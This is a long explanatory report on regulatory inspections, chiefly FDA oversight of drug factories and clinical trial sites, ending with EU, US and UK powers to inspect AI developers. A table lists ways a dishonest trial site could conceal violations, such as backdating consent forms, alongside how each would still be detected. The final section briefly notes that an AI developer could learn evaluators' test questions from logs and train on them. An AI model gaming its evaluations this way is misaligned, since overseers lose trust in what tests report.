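The foreign rate is more than double the domestic one, although the factories are equally good. These numbers are invented, but the FDA's overall results have shifted this way before. In fiscal year 2021, when the pandemic had stopped most routine visits, 30 percent of drug factory inspections ended in official action, compared with 13 percent in 2019. The number of such results did not rise, but the percentage did because the FDA had mostly stopped visiting the factories where it would have found little.

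Two other FDA practices could raise the foreign rate. The FDA accepts European regulators' inspection reports in place of some of its own visits, and did so more than 160 times in fiscal year 2020. Many of those factories would probably have done well in an FDA inspection, but they are left out of the rate if the FDA counts only its own inspections. Since fiscal year 2021, its model for choosing which factories to inspect has also adjusted the scores of factories in countries with better compliance, which presumably makes the FDA visit them less often.

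If 12 weeks' warning helps factories hide violations, the FDA's foreign results understate the problem, and conditions could be worse abroad than at home even though official action is equally common in both places. This is a reasonable argument for surprise inspections, and it doesn't depend on the claim that violations are twice as common. The FDA's pilot has not yet produced the comparison needed to measure how large the effect is.

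### What the pilots mean for trial sites

The expansion does not cover trial sites. The FDA mentioned only manufacturing facilities in its announcement, and its December 2025 guidance kept advance notice as the general rule for research inspections.

It can be hard to tell whether an FDA warning letter concerns a clinical trial. *FDA warns four firms in India and Germany for GMP, BIMO violations* (Eglovitch, 2026) covers four letters, two of which followed unannounced inspections. One of the four went to an Indian contract research organisation, but it concerned nonclinical studies, which do not involve human participants.

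The pilot's results will also be hard to apply to trial sites once they appear. The pilot compares at most 72 hours' notice with at least eight weeks', whereas an American trial site usually gets up to five days. If factories with eight weeks' notice turn out to hide a great deal, that would be a reason to shorten the longer notice that foreign trial sites get, but little evidence on whether the FDA should go from five days' notice to none at American sites.

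Factories also have much more reason than trial sites to expect a visit. In fiscal year 2023, the FDA did 212 inspections in India, where it had 592 factories on its list, or more than one inspection for every three factories. A factory manager who no longer gets a warning has to keep the place ready all year. But a doctor whose trial site has about a 1 percent chance of ever being inspected may not bother to prepare, whether or not inspections are announced.

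## Do unannounced inspections find more than announced ones?

The FDA's factory pilot hasn't yet produced a comparison of inspections with and without notice, but researchers have compared the two in hospitals, nursing homes, food plants and fish markets, with conflicting results. In Danish hospitals, inspectors found about as many problems whether or not they gave notice. In Finnish food plants, inspectors found serious problems more than twice as often when they came unannounced.

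People who debate surprise inspections often mix up three questions: whether inspectors find more violations on the day, whether people follow the rules better between visits, and whether anyone ends up better off, for example because fewer patients die. The answers can conflict. If managers obey the rules all year because they fear surprise visits, compliance improves but inspectors find fewer violations.

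### Violations found on the day

The strongest study is a randomised trial in Denmark, where public hospitals must go through accreditation, a regular check against national quality standards. Doctors had complained that preparing for these inspections took time away from patients, so the accreditation institute wanted to know whether to stop announcing them. For *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues invited all 30 public hospitals, and 23 took part. They randomly assigned 12 to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones.

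All 23 hospitals received a date for a meeting with their management and were left to assume that the inspectors would come two days earlier. The inspectors came when expected to the 11 announced hospitals, but about three months before they were expected to the other 12. Teams of one doctor and one nurse then rated each department they visited on 113 indicators, such as whether staff identified patients correctly.

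| | With notice | Without notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 11 | 12 |
| Ratings | 7,683 | 8,519 |
| Ratings below full compliance | 3.5 percent | 4.0 percent |

The researchers had expected surprise to double the share of problems from 5 to 10 percent. They estimated an actual increase of 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a decrease of 1.3 points to an increase of 2.5. A rise of five points is therefore unlikely, but the trial is less conclusive than one would expect from 16,202 ratings. Ratings from the same hospital were much more alike than the researchers had planned for, so each additional rating added little information. And because problems were so rare, an increase of 2.5 points would still mean that surprise inspections found about 70 percent more of them.

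The more serious weakness is that the institute had agreed not to publish the results or use them for accreditation, so the announced hospitals had no formal reason to prepare. If they didn't prepare, both groups received much the same inspection. Ehlers and colleagues considered this possibility and found no evidence that hospitals had agreed among themselves not to prepare, but a single hospital could have decided that on its own. A clinical investigator who may receive a warning letter has much more reason to prepare.

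A Dutch study reached a similar result with a weaker design. *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) reviewed the literature, which yielded only three relevant articles, and then compared two inspections of the same nursing homes, the first unannounced and the second announced. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks or different ones. They did give inspectors a better view of the care that residents received, while the announced visits were better for assessing how the home was organised. The comparison is hard to interpret because the unannounced visit always came first. Homes could correct problems before the second visit, which would make announced inspections seem less effective, but inspectors also knew where to look by then, which would make them seem more effective.

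*An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes* (Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues, 2012) gave 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices in Australia two days' notice of an inspection and compared their ratings with those from their last ordinary inspection. The usual notice was four months for the healthcare organisations and a year for the general practices. Overall ratings were similar, but at short notice more organisations fell below the threshold for accreditation, and they did worse on clinical standards. There was little difference on administrative standards. This evidence is suggestive at best, because all 27 had volunteered and some may have got worse since their last inspection.

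#### Food plants and childcare centres

The largest differences come from Finland. Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén (2022), in *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, examined routine inspections of meat, fish and dairy plants from 2016 to 2019. Inspectors found faults that impaired food safety or misled consumers in 6.7 percent of 2,929 announced inspections and 16.4 percent of 828 unannounced ones, or 2.4 times as often. The ratio varied widely with what they were checking:

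| What inspectors checked | Serious faults without notice, relative to with notice |
|---|---|
| Display of the last inspection report | 11.7 times as common |
| Hygiene in food storage | 9.2 times |
| Staff's working and protective clothing | 7.8 times |
| Cleanliness and order of the premises | 4.5 times |
| Maintenance of the premises | 3.1 times |
| The plant's own sampling and tests | 2.2 times |

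A manager can pin up a report in a minute and hand out clean coats in an hour. Repairing a floor takes longer, and a plant that has missed months of laboratory tests can't produce the results in a few days unless it forges them.

These inspections were not assigned at random, however, so inspectors may have surprised the plants they trusted least. Differences in the types of plant inspected explain little of the gap. Meat plants, which had the worst results, made up 49 percent of the unannounced inspections and 39 percent of the announced ones, but giving both groups the same mix of plants lowers the overall ratio only from 2.4 to 2.2. The researchers could not test the differences statistically because many plants appeared in the data several times.

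The laboratory tests give a rough estimate of the rest of the bias, because advance notice should barely affect their results. Their factor of 2.2 may therefore mostly reflect which plants the inspectors chose to inspect without notice. If the same bias applies to storage hygiene, notice still has a large effect there, a factor of about four (9.2 ÷ 2.2) rather than nine.

An American study suggests that notice mainly helps the worst performers. Fiene (1996) sent inspectors unannounced to a random sample of childcare centres that had had an announced inspection within the previous six months, according to *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017), a review for Australia's health standards commission. Centres that had done well did about as well again, but those that had done poorly did even worse. Chance alone would usually have made the poor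 centres look better the second time, because unusually bad results tend to be followed by ones closer to the average, so these centres had probably been hiding some of their problems.

### What notice can erase

These studies suggest that unannounced inspections find more than announced ones when the result matters to the people under inspection, they have something to hide, and they can hide it before an announced inspection. The Finnish plants met all three conditions, at least for hygiene. The Danish hospitals had little at stake and complied with about 96 percent of what the inspectors checked. Much of what the inspectors checked was routine, such as how nurses gave out medicines, and staff can't easily change such habits for two days.

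The third condition is the most useful for trial sites, because it can be applied to each kind of violation separately. The table sorts some common ones by what a dishonest site could do after the FDA calls:

| Violation | What the site could do after the call | What could still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing consent form | Sign one and backdate it | The patient's account, or a form version that did not exist on that date |
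| Wrong entries in the drug ledger | Rewrite the ledger | The sponsor's shipping records and the leftover drug |
| Staff doing tests without authorisation | Backdate the list of delegated tasks | Training records held by the sponsor |
| Missed blood test | Write a result into the chart | The outside laboratory, which never received a sample |
| Unreported hospital stay | Remove a note from the chart | The hospital's own records |
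| Invented patient | Fill gaps in the chart | The absence of pharmacy, laboratory and appointment records |
| Patient who did not qualify | Alter the medical history | Other doctors' records and data the sponsor already has |
| Wrong dose, already reported | Almost nothing | The data submitted to the FDA |

Surprise helps most with violations where the main evidence is a paper record kept at the site. It helps least with violations such as invented patients. A careful doctor will have completed the false charts long before the inspection is announced, and a careless one will have left traces at the laboratory or the pharmacy, which the inspector can check whether or not the site knows about the visit.

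How a site keeps its records can move a violation up or down the table. If patients sign consent forms on a tablet that sends a time-stamped copy to an outside server, the site can no longer backdate a missing form unnoticed. The FDA could then give weeks of notice without losing that evidence. But a clinic that runs its own laboratory and can edit its records could change even blood test results before inspectors arrive.

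The food plants are a poor guide to trial sites in one respect. Most of the large differences between announced and unannounced inspections there concern conditions that an inspector can see, such as dirty storerooms and missing coats, and a finished trial has almost none of these. In an ongoing trial, an inspector can see who actually measures the patients, whether anyone explains the consent form, and at what temperature the site keeps the drug. Unannounced inspections are therefore more useful at ongoing trials, which the FDA seldom inspects.

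### Conduct between visits

To find out whether surprise inspections make people behave better when no inspector is present, researchers need a measure of conduct that doesn't come from the inspectors. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, got one by sending trained shoppers into Chilean street markets to try to buy hake, a popular fish, during the September ban on its sale. Chile imposes the ban every year while hake reproduce.

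Municipalities organise the vendors into groups that move between markets together. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of the 106 groups to visits by government inspectors, 39 on a fixed weekly schedule and 44 on days that varied at random. Some groups got one visit a week and others got several. Predictable visits worked less well than random ones, and became less effective as vendors learned to sell on other days or in other markets.

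The vendors also learned to get around the inspections. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put it on ice and claimed to have bought it legally in August, and inspectors tended to let them off. Where the government used inspections alone, the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake fell by about 18 percentage points relative to markets without intervention. The share selling hake in any form fell by only 13 points, and the uncertainty is large enough that the true effect could be zero. An inspector who counted only the fish on display would have overestimated how well the ban was working.

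The model in the paper shows why both predictability and frequency matter. A vendor gains v from selling hake, pays a fine Ω if caught, and believes that an inspector will come with probability θ. Hiding the fish costs c and gives the vendor a chance g of escaping the fine during an inspection. The expected gains are:

- Selling openly: v − Ωθ
- Selling secretly: v − Ωθ(1 − g) − c
- Not selling: 0

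If an inspector comes every Monday, θ is 1 on Mondays and 0 on other days, so the vendor stops selling only on Mondays. If the inspector comes on a random day out of five, θ is 0.2 every day, and a fine of more than five times the gain is enough to stop open sales all week. Vendors also learn from each visit what inspectors overlook, which raises g. This would explain the paper's more surprising result, that frequent inspections worked less well than infrequent ones.

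By the same arithmetic, random visits work less well than predictable ones if the fine is only three times the gain. They deter nobody on any day, whereas the inspector who always comes on Monday at least stops sales on Mondays. Spreading a small number of inspections thinly works only if the penalty is high enough, and the earlier estimate of the odds of official action suggests that for trial sites it may not be.

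Air pollution provides similar evidence on a larger scale. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors run only once every six days, on a public schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data and found that the air was significantly worse on the days in between. The gap was widest when a city was in danger of breaking the federal limits, and cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Office of Inspector General (2025) later concluded that such monitoring had led to underreported pollution. At sites with monitors that run every third day, soot was about 9 percent higher when the monitors were off, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026).

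In both cases, people know the schedule long in advance, which is different from getting a telephone call five days before a single visit. But trial sites have something like a schedule too, because doctors can expect any FDA inspection to come after the trial has ended. The months in which patients take the drug therefore resemble the days when the monitor is off.

There is limited evidence on how hospitals behave between visits. The Joint Commission, the main American accreditation body, switched to unannounced inspections in 2006, and Ehlers and colleagues report that studies of hospital performance showed no clear effect.

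### Patient outcomes

The best-known study of outcomes, *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017), covers Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 American hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compares patients admitted during an unannounced Joint Commission inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The study is often cited as support for unannounced inspections, but it doesn't compare them with announced ones.

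Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the other weeks. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That is about 290 fewer deaths among the roughly 245,000 patients admitted during inspections, though the true number could plausibly be from 20 to 540. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was three times as large.

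All of these inspections were unannounced, so the study shows what happened while inspectors were in the building. Deaths rose again after they left. An announced inspection might have had the same effect, a larger one because staff would start paying attention earlier, or a smaller one because preparation would keep them away from patients. Rates of infection and other safety problems did not change significantly, so it isn't clear what staff did differently. Jena suggested in Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* that closer attention may have improved doctors' decisions.

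Inspections may help even when compliance scores don't show it. After Hurricane Ian, residents of nursing homes with overdue safety inspections were more likely to end up in hospital, according to *Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes*. Among homes with up-to-date inspections, passing made no detectable difference. Deaths did not differ by inspection timing or compliance. Homes with overdue inspections may have differed in other ways, and this study, too, doesn't show whether giving notice matters.

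### What surprise costs

The Danish trial gives some reason to doubt the usual objections to unannounced inspections, which are that inspectors waste trips, the staff they need are away and the visit disrupts care. Its inspectors reported no shortage of time, records or staff during unannounced visits, and hospital employees reacted positively. In the American study, hospitals admitted as many patients during inspections as in other weeks and kept them just as long, and fewer of them died.

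But a hospital is open every day and always has someone in charge, whereas a trial site may be a private practice where one doctor does research one day a week. The objections are probably right for small sites but exaggerated for large ones.

Wasted trips raise the cost of each completed inspection. If a share w of surprise trips fail, each successful one has to find 1/(1 − w) times as much as an announced inspection to make up for them. With one failure in ten, that is 11 percent more, which surprise could easily achieve where sites would hide a lot if given notice. If half the trips fail, it is twice as much.

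Advance notice also has drawbacks, mostly for the people being inspected. Hospitals may spend months preparing documents that nobody would otherwise need, and Klerks and colleagues found evidence that unannounced inspections reduced this work. The reduction may take time to appear, because organisations put a lot of work into training staff for their first unannounced inspection. Hinchcliff and colleagues note that some health workers find unannounced inspections stressful and feel tested rather than supported.

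Unannounced inspections also carry a risk of tip-offs that announced ones don't, because an inspector or a clerk can sell a warning of a secret visit. An agency that relies on surprise therefore needs to limit how many people know the schedule, which is harder abroad, where visas and travel arrangements involve other governments.

### Between notice and surprise

Regulators can give a very short warning instead of weeks or none. This can solve the problem of absent staff without giving a site much time to hide anything. Kosola and colleagues cite a study of restaurants and similar businesses by Nwako (2017), in which one day's notice affected the grades. One hour's notice let managers prepare for the visit but did not leave enough time to correct violations. At a trial site, an hour would be enough time to call back a doctor who was at lunch, but not to fetch files from a warehouse.

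Another approach is to announce a period and keep the date secret. Accreditation Canada gives hospitals a three-month window in which inspectors may arrive at any time. In the Australian version, the organisation knows the window and gets two days' notice of the visit.

If the agency picks a date at random from a fixed window, with every day equally likely, the chance of a visit rises each day that nobody comes. In a window of 60 working days, it starts at 1 in 60, reaches 1 in 5 when five days are left, and is 100 percent on the last day. A hospital could therefore relax at the beginning and prepare towards the end. The agency can avoid this by drawing lots every morning with a fixed chance of 1 in 60, but then about 36 percent of hospitals would not be visited during the window. It could also reserve the right to come twice.

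Telling a site the period in which an inspector will come, but not the day, works well for checking conditions that people have to maintain, such as cleanliness or staffing. A hospital has to keep its wards clean every day until the inspector arrives. This kind of notice works badly for records, because a consent form only has to be forged once. If the FDA told a trial site to expect an inspector at some point in the next three months, a dishonest doctor would have up to three months to fix the files, though he wouldn't know the exact deadline. For a finished trial, five days' notice of a fixed date is better because it leaves at most five days to alter the records after notice is given.

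The FDA could avoid this by announcing inspections without naming the sites. *Publication of inspection frameworks* describes a similar practice at the Dutch health inspectorate, which announces a topic, such as hygiene in operating theatres, and then makes unannounced visits over the following months. Every hospital has a reason to check its own theatres, but none knows whether it will be visited. For a drug trial, the FDA could tell the sponsor at the start that it will visit a few of the 100 sites while patients are still taking the drug. Each site would know only that it has a few percent chance of a visit.

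Fiene concluded from the childcare study that surprise inspections are valuable for poor performers but may be a waste of effort for everyone else. Hinchcliff and colleagues similarly suggest that when a hospital fails standards in an announced inspection, inspectors use an unannounced visit to follow up on them. Returning to a finished trial would achieve little, but some clinical investigators run one trial after another. If an investigator does poorly in one inspection, the FDA could visit their next trial unannounced, while there is still time to protect its patients.

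## How is misconduct found at sites that no inspector visits?

The FDA never inspects about 99 of every 100 trial sites. If a doctor at one of them invents data, the sponsor's monitors may notice, a colleague may report it, or a statistician may see that the numbers look wrong. A foreign regulator may also warn the FDA, or the FDA may ask the site for records and review them remotely.

### Monitoring by the sponsor

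Sponsors' monitors check far more sites than the FDA does, and they do so while the trial is running, when the site can still correct a wrong dose. In the Florida case, the sponsor noticed the unbroken seals before any FDA inspector arrived.

Sponsors pay for trials and want them to succeed, so a sponsor whose drug works has a reason to find sites that invent results. Invented results often bear no relation to the treatment a patient was on, so they reduce the measured difference between drug and placebo. If a share f of the results are of this kind, the measured effect shrinks to 1 − f of its true size, and the trial needs about 1/(1 − f)² times as many patients to detect it. With one result in ten invented this way, the trial needs about 23 percent more patients. Sponsors have much less reason to question a site where the drug appears to work unusually well.

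In bioequivalence studies, the sponsor's interest is more one-sided. It wants to show that its generic behaves like the original, so a contractor that always delivers this result is convenient.

Like FDA inspectors, monitors can miss a false number that appears both in the site's records and in the data it reported. The FDA may never hear about the problems monitors do find. Federal rules require a sponsor to notify the agency if it ends a clinical investigator's participation for non-compliance, but the sponsor may instead get the investigator to comply. Most generic-drug studies are exempt from these rules.

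### Complaints and required reports

GAO reported in 2024 that the FDA's drug centre receives about 600 to 800 referrals a year concerning possible misconduct in clinical research. The FDA's own count for 2025 was above 1,000. Most are reports that institutional review boards are required to make, and the rest come from sponsors, whistleblowers and the public. Staff judge whether each referral is credible and give priority to falsified data, harm to participants and studies of vulnerable people.

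If the FDA already plans to inspect the same party for a marketing application, it may investigate the complaint during that visit. This saves a trip, but the FDA usually announces application inspections. Unless it makes an exception, the suspected site gets advance notice that it would not have got from an inspection prompted only by the complaint.

Review boards are good at reporting problems that clinical investigators tell them about, such as a missed consent form or a departure from the protocol. They don't normally compare patients' charts with the submitted data, and a doctor who invents patients won't report it to the board. A nurse or study coordinator might, but only if they know about it and are willing to risk their job. Patients can complain about how the site treated them, but they rarely see the data it submitted about them.

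### Screening the data

Statistical screening can detect possible misconduct without a witness. Real measurements vary in ways that people find hard to imitate, so statisticians look for sites where patients differ too little from one another, blood pressures end in the same digit too often, or visits fall on public holidays. They also look for patients with nearly identical results.

The main problem is false alarms. Suppose a trial has 100 sites, one of them dishonest, and a computer runs 20 independent tests on each. If each test wrongly flags an honest site 1 percent of the time, the chance that an honest site is flagged at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. So about 18 honest sites will look suspicious, often for harmless reasons such as an old blood pressure gauge that staff read to the nearest ten.

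Suppose the tests also flag the dishonest site 80 percent of the time. If the FDA then inspects four of the roughly 19 flagged sites at random, it reaches the dishonest one about 17 percent of the time (0.8 × 4/19), compared with 4 percent if it picks four at random from all 100 sites. Screening makes the FDA about four times as likely to reach the dishonest site in this example, but someone still has to visit the flagged sites to find out which one is dishonest.

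Small sites are harder to screen, since data from five patients can show almost any pattern by chance. Bioequivalence studies are easier to screen because the laboratory measures the drug in each volunteer's blood many times after each dose. This gives a detailed curve for each volunteer, and two people's curves should seldom match.

### Panexcell and Synchron

FDA staff found matching curves at two unconnected contract research organisations in India, Panexcell and Synchron, which they inspected in the same week of November 2019. Both firms ran bioequivalence studies for generic drug makers.

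In a typical study of this kind, healthy volunteers take the generic on one occasion and the original on another. Analysts then calculate the average ratio of generic to original for peak blood concentration and for total exposure over time. The generic normally passes if the 90 percent confidence interval for each ratio lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

The inspectors asked each firm to split one study into earlier and later volunteers and repeat the analysis. The ratios for peak concentration, from the FDA's letters to Synchron and Panexcell, were:

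| Study | Earlier volunteers | Later volunteers | All volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchron (41 and 31 people) | 1.356, fails | 0.735, fails | 1.035, passes |
| Panexcell (12 and 12 people) | 0.713, fails | 1.418, fails | 1.005, passes |

At Synchron, the generic produced a much higher peak than the original in the first 41 people and a much lower one in the next 31. At Panexcell it was the other way round. Healthy volunteers don't change like this halfway through a study. The firm compares the two drugs using a ratio of geometric averages, so the differences cancel out when it pools the two halves. For Panexcell, the pooled ratio is √(0.7126 × 1.4180) = 1.005, which is almost no difference between the drugs.

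The later ratio in each study is also close to the reciprocal of the earlier one. At Synchron, the earlier ratio was 1.356, which has a reciprocal of 0.737, and the later ratio the firm reported was 0.735. This is roughly what would happen if someone reused blood from the earlier volunteers, swapped the labels for the two drugs and reported the results under the later volunteers' numbers.

The individual curves support the same conclusion. The FDA found 16 pairs of Synchron volunteers with nearly identical curves, and each pair had one person from the earlier group and one from the later. If the matches had arisen by chance, about half should have been between people in the same group. The probability that all 16 would be between people in different groups is less than 1 in 50,000.

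At Synchron, the inspectors also found a notebook among loose papers. One page listed 14 of the 16 pairs, and someone had written "B.F." after the last one. The firm said this probably meant "batch failure", and the only batch that failed in the study contained that pair. Synchron later said that an employee had used the notebook to keep track of samples taken before dosing that needed a second analysis. The FDA checked this against the firm's records. Samples from 66 volunteers had needed a second analysis, but the page listed only 28 people, and for 13 of them the employee had never taken the relevant samples out of the freezer.

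#### The firms' defence

Both firms said their own investigations had found no errors that explained the results. They argued that the drugs' effects vary widely between people or occasions. The FDA replied that high variability should appear throughout the study, and that it makes identical curves less likely.

Synchron also pointed to four other studies with the same split to argue that such patterns occur naturally. The FDA took them as a sign of a systemic problem, since it had not seen the pattern in comparable studies by other firms. Synchron's other evidence was a reanalysis of stored samples that the World Health Organization had requested, but measuring a sample again can only confirm what it contains, so the reanalysis could not show whose blood was in the tubes.

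Panexcell removed the volunteers with suspicious data from the second study in which inspectors had found matching curves, and showed that the generic still passed. The FDA did not accept this analysis because it did not explain how the false data had arisen or show whether the remaining data were any better.

#### What earlier inspections had missed

Synchron told the FDA that several regulators, including the FDA itself, had inspected it before without raising such concerns, but it did not say how many times. The earlier inspectors may have looked at honest studies, or they may have missed the fraud by checking only the paperwork. The FDA agreed that the study's records were complete, so an inspector who only compared them with the submitted data might have found nothing wrong.

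EU inspections of Synchron had already found irregularities, according to EMA's *Start of a review concerning the conduct of studies at Synchron* (2022), and studies in European marketing applications had raised similar concerns.

After its 2019 inspections, the FDA did not list the suspicious data on Synchron's Form 483, and it issued no Form 483 to Panexcell. It continued to analyse data the firms had produced for other applications, and by March 2021 it had found similar anomalies in six more studies from Synchron and eleven from Panexcell. In September 2021, almost two years after the inspections, it rejected all study data from both firms.

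#### What became of the drugs

The FDA let the affected generics stay on the American market. According to its *Questions and Answers Regarding Data Integrity Violations at Panexcell Clinical Lab*, it gave the companies 30 days to say whether they would repeat the studies elsewhere or withdraw their products. In the meantime, it changed the drugs' rating to "BX", which means the evidence is too weak to show that they work like the original. Doctors could still prescribe them, but the FDA no longer recommended that pharmacists substitute them automatically. It found no signal of serious safety risks in reports from patients and doctors.

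The European Union was stricter and suspended around 100 medicines that Synchron had tested, according to EMA's *Synchron*, although individual countries could postpone a suspension if patients had no good alternative. Eight medicines avoided suspension after a second review because another study supported them. The EMA found no evidence that any of the drugs had harmed patients or failed to work, but a generic that the body absorbs somewhat too well or too poorly may not cause problems that anyone would trace to it.

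### Warnings from foreign regulators

The FDA has agreements with regulators in Europe, Canada, Japan and Britain that let them exchange confidential inspection reports. According to GAO, the FDA signed the first in 2003 and has formally exchanged information on clinical research since 2009. In 2022 it received 20 documents about 11 marketing applications and sent 76 documents about 52 applications.

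Officials told GAO that, unlike some European reports on drug factories, these documents can't replace an FDA inspection, because each country inspects clinical research against different rules. The documents can still inform a review.

Warnings have gone in both directions between the FDA and European regulators. The EMA began its review of Synchron after the FDA rejected the firm's data. With Synapse, another Indian contract research organisation, Europe acted first. The trade article *GCP Inspection Reveals Deficiencies at CRO in India* reports that the Spanish medicines agency inspected Synapse in November 2020 and November 2022. In July 2023 the EMA began a review of more than 400 medicines, and it recommended suspending many of them. Citeline's *US FDA Deems Synapse’s Clinical Trials ‘Unacceptable’* reports that the FDA then also declared Synapse's studies unacceptable.

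Such exchanges can save a second regulator from having to discover the same fraud, but they can be slow. The European decision on Synchron became legally binding in November 2022, three years after the FDA's inspection, and patients could have been taking the medicines throughout that time.

One regulator also has to find the problem first, and sometimes only a visit can do that. At GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, French inspectors discovered in 2014 that staff had manipulated volunteers' electrocardiograms, apparently over at least five years. These heart traces were for checking the volunteers' health, not for measuring how much drug they had absorbed, so screening the blood results would not have revealed the manipulation.

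The EMA reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines studied at the site, according to Bionity's *GVK Biosciences*. More than 300 had enough evidence from other sources. The EMA recommended suspending the other 700 or so, unless a country considered a medicine critical for its patients.

### Remote regulatory assessments

When the pandemic stopped most travel, the FDA began to assess research sites remotely. GAO found that the FDA did 321 remote assessments of clinical research from fiscal year 2020 to 1 March 2023. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the agency did not track all of them at first. Most concerned bioequivalence studies. The FDA approved four brand-name drugs using remote assessments and other alternatives to inspection, and used the same methods to evaluate the organisations behind bioequivalence or laboratory studies for 285 drugs.

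The FDA says that a remote assessment is no substitute for an inspection, but during the pandemic it often used remote assessments in place of inspections. It did so mostly for bioequivalence studies, the kind that Panexcell and Synchron had falsified.

FDA's *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025), final guidance issued that June, explains how the agency uses its 2022 power to demand records before or instead of an inspection. A site that refuses to send records may be breaking the law. Live video of the premises remains voluntary. The FDA won't take enforcement action just because a site declines it, but may send an inspector instead.

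#### Time to change the records

The guidance suggests that a site may get 15 calendar days to send its records, or 30 if it has to translate them. American trial sites usually get no more than five days' notice of an inspection, so a dishonest site could have at least three times as long to prepare for a remote assessment. This wait worried the inspectors who told GAO that sites can edit or create documents.

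The FDA can ask for records sooner if it has a good reason. The guidance cites deadlines for reviewing an application as examples, but also mentions "other time-sensitive reasons", which could include the risk of tampering. The agency can also ask for read-only access to a site's database or have staff open it on a shared screen. If the system has a reliable audit trail, the reviewer can see any changes the site made after the request.

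Remote assessments don't necessarily save time. Seven of the 15 inspectors told GAO that getting and reading the documents can take at least as long as a visit, and four described practical problems such as trouble opening electronic files. Nine preferred to inspect on site, and none preferred to work remotely.

A remote reviewer also has to know what to ask for. The FDA would not have known to request the notebook at Synchron, and the firm had good reason not to volunteer it. After the inspection, Synchron told the FDA that it had removed spiral notebooks from its analytical department. This may improve its record-keeping, but it also makes a future inspector less likely to find such a page.

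### When a visit is still necessary

Data analysis can replace much of an inspection if the FDA only has to decide whether to trust a study. At Panexcell, the inspectors found no notebook, and the FDA relied mainly on patterns in the data and on the firm's failure to explain them. It could reject the results without knowing who had handled the samples, and it could have asked for the same recalculation by letter.

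Before the FDA can disqualify a clinical investigator, it has to show what that person did. An odd pattern in the data seldom proves this, because a colleague or the contractor's laboratory could have produced it. Original records, leftover drug and interviews with staff can help show who was responsible.

The FDA has also used suspicious data to decide where to send inspectors. In February 2024 it warned of a rise in fabricated and duplicated data in applications for medical devices, and within weeks it inspected two laboratories in China, MedTech Dive reported. It sent both laboratories warning letters that September. They test devices and are not trial sites, but the FDA could respond to suspicious trial data in the same way.

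The FDA says remote assessments can also help it set priorities for inspection. If it finds a problem remotely and then inspects, it confirms the problem on site before listing it on a Form 483. But it can also base a warning letter on a remote assessment alone.

Institutional review boards are the best candidates for fully remote checks because they have no patients to examine or drugs to count. Two of the inspectors told GAO that remote assessment could suit boards, since inspecting one mostly involves a standard set of documents that the FDA can request all at once. The FDA began piloting this in 2023. A board could still alter its minutes, however.

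A small clinic in a large trial is much harder to check without a visit. If its doctor invents two patients with ordinary results, the screen has too little data to detect them, and a foreign regulator is unlikely to have visited. A nurse may report the doctor, or a monitor may notice that the pharmacy never dispensed the drug. Otherwise, the invented patients will probably stay in the trial's results.

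## Who can inspect AI developers now, and with how much notice?

AI developers test their own models, much as drug companies run their own trials, and regulators mostly see what the developers report. FDA inspectors choose when to visit a trial site, where they compare the reported results with the original records. As of December 2026, the European Union has a similar power over AI developers, but it covers AI products, not the models inside them. British and American officials rely on documents that developers prepare and access that developers agree to give.

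| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | Notice | Developers covered | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU information requests | Documents and answers the developer sends | Deadline set in each request | Makers of general-purpose models; more than 30 have reportedly had requests | Fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| EU model evaluations | The model, its code and the computers that host it | Deadline set in each decision | The same makers | The same fine |
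| EU on-site inspections | Premises in the EU, records and staff | None required | Makers of AI products built on their own models, and very large platforms | Police help and daily penalties |
| California's SB 53 | Published plans, incident reports and risk summaries | No visits | Developers of the largest models, probably fewer than a dozen | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | No visits | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
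| British and US government testing | Models, as agreed | Agreed with the developer | Those that volunteer | No legal penalty |
| Private evaluations | Whatever the contract allows | Agreed with the developer | Those that hire or invite an evaluator | No legal penalty |

### EU powers over models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. Developers must document these models, and developers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission says the duties have applied since August 2025, but that it could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

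The milder of the European Commission's two investigative powers under the EU AI Act is to request information. According to *Article 91*, a page in the Commission's online guide to the Act, it can ask developers for the documents they must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose and set a deadline, but the Act doesn't fix a minimum or maximum time for the reply.

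*Article 92* of the EU AI Act also lets the European Commission itself evaluate a model when the information it has received is insufficient to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member countries.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then set detailed rules for these evaluations. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, a developer could learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

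If a developer refuses to supply the information or give access to the model, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion could face a fine of almost €1.1 billion.

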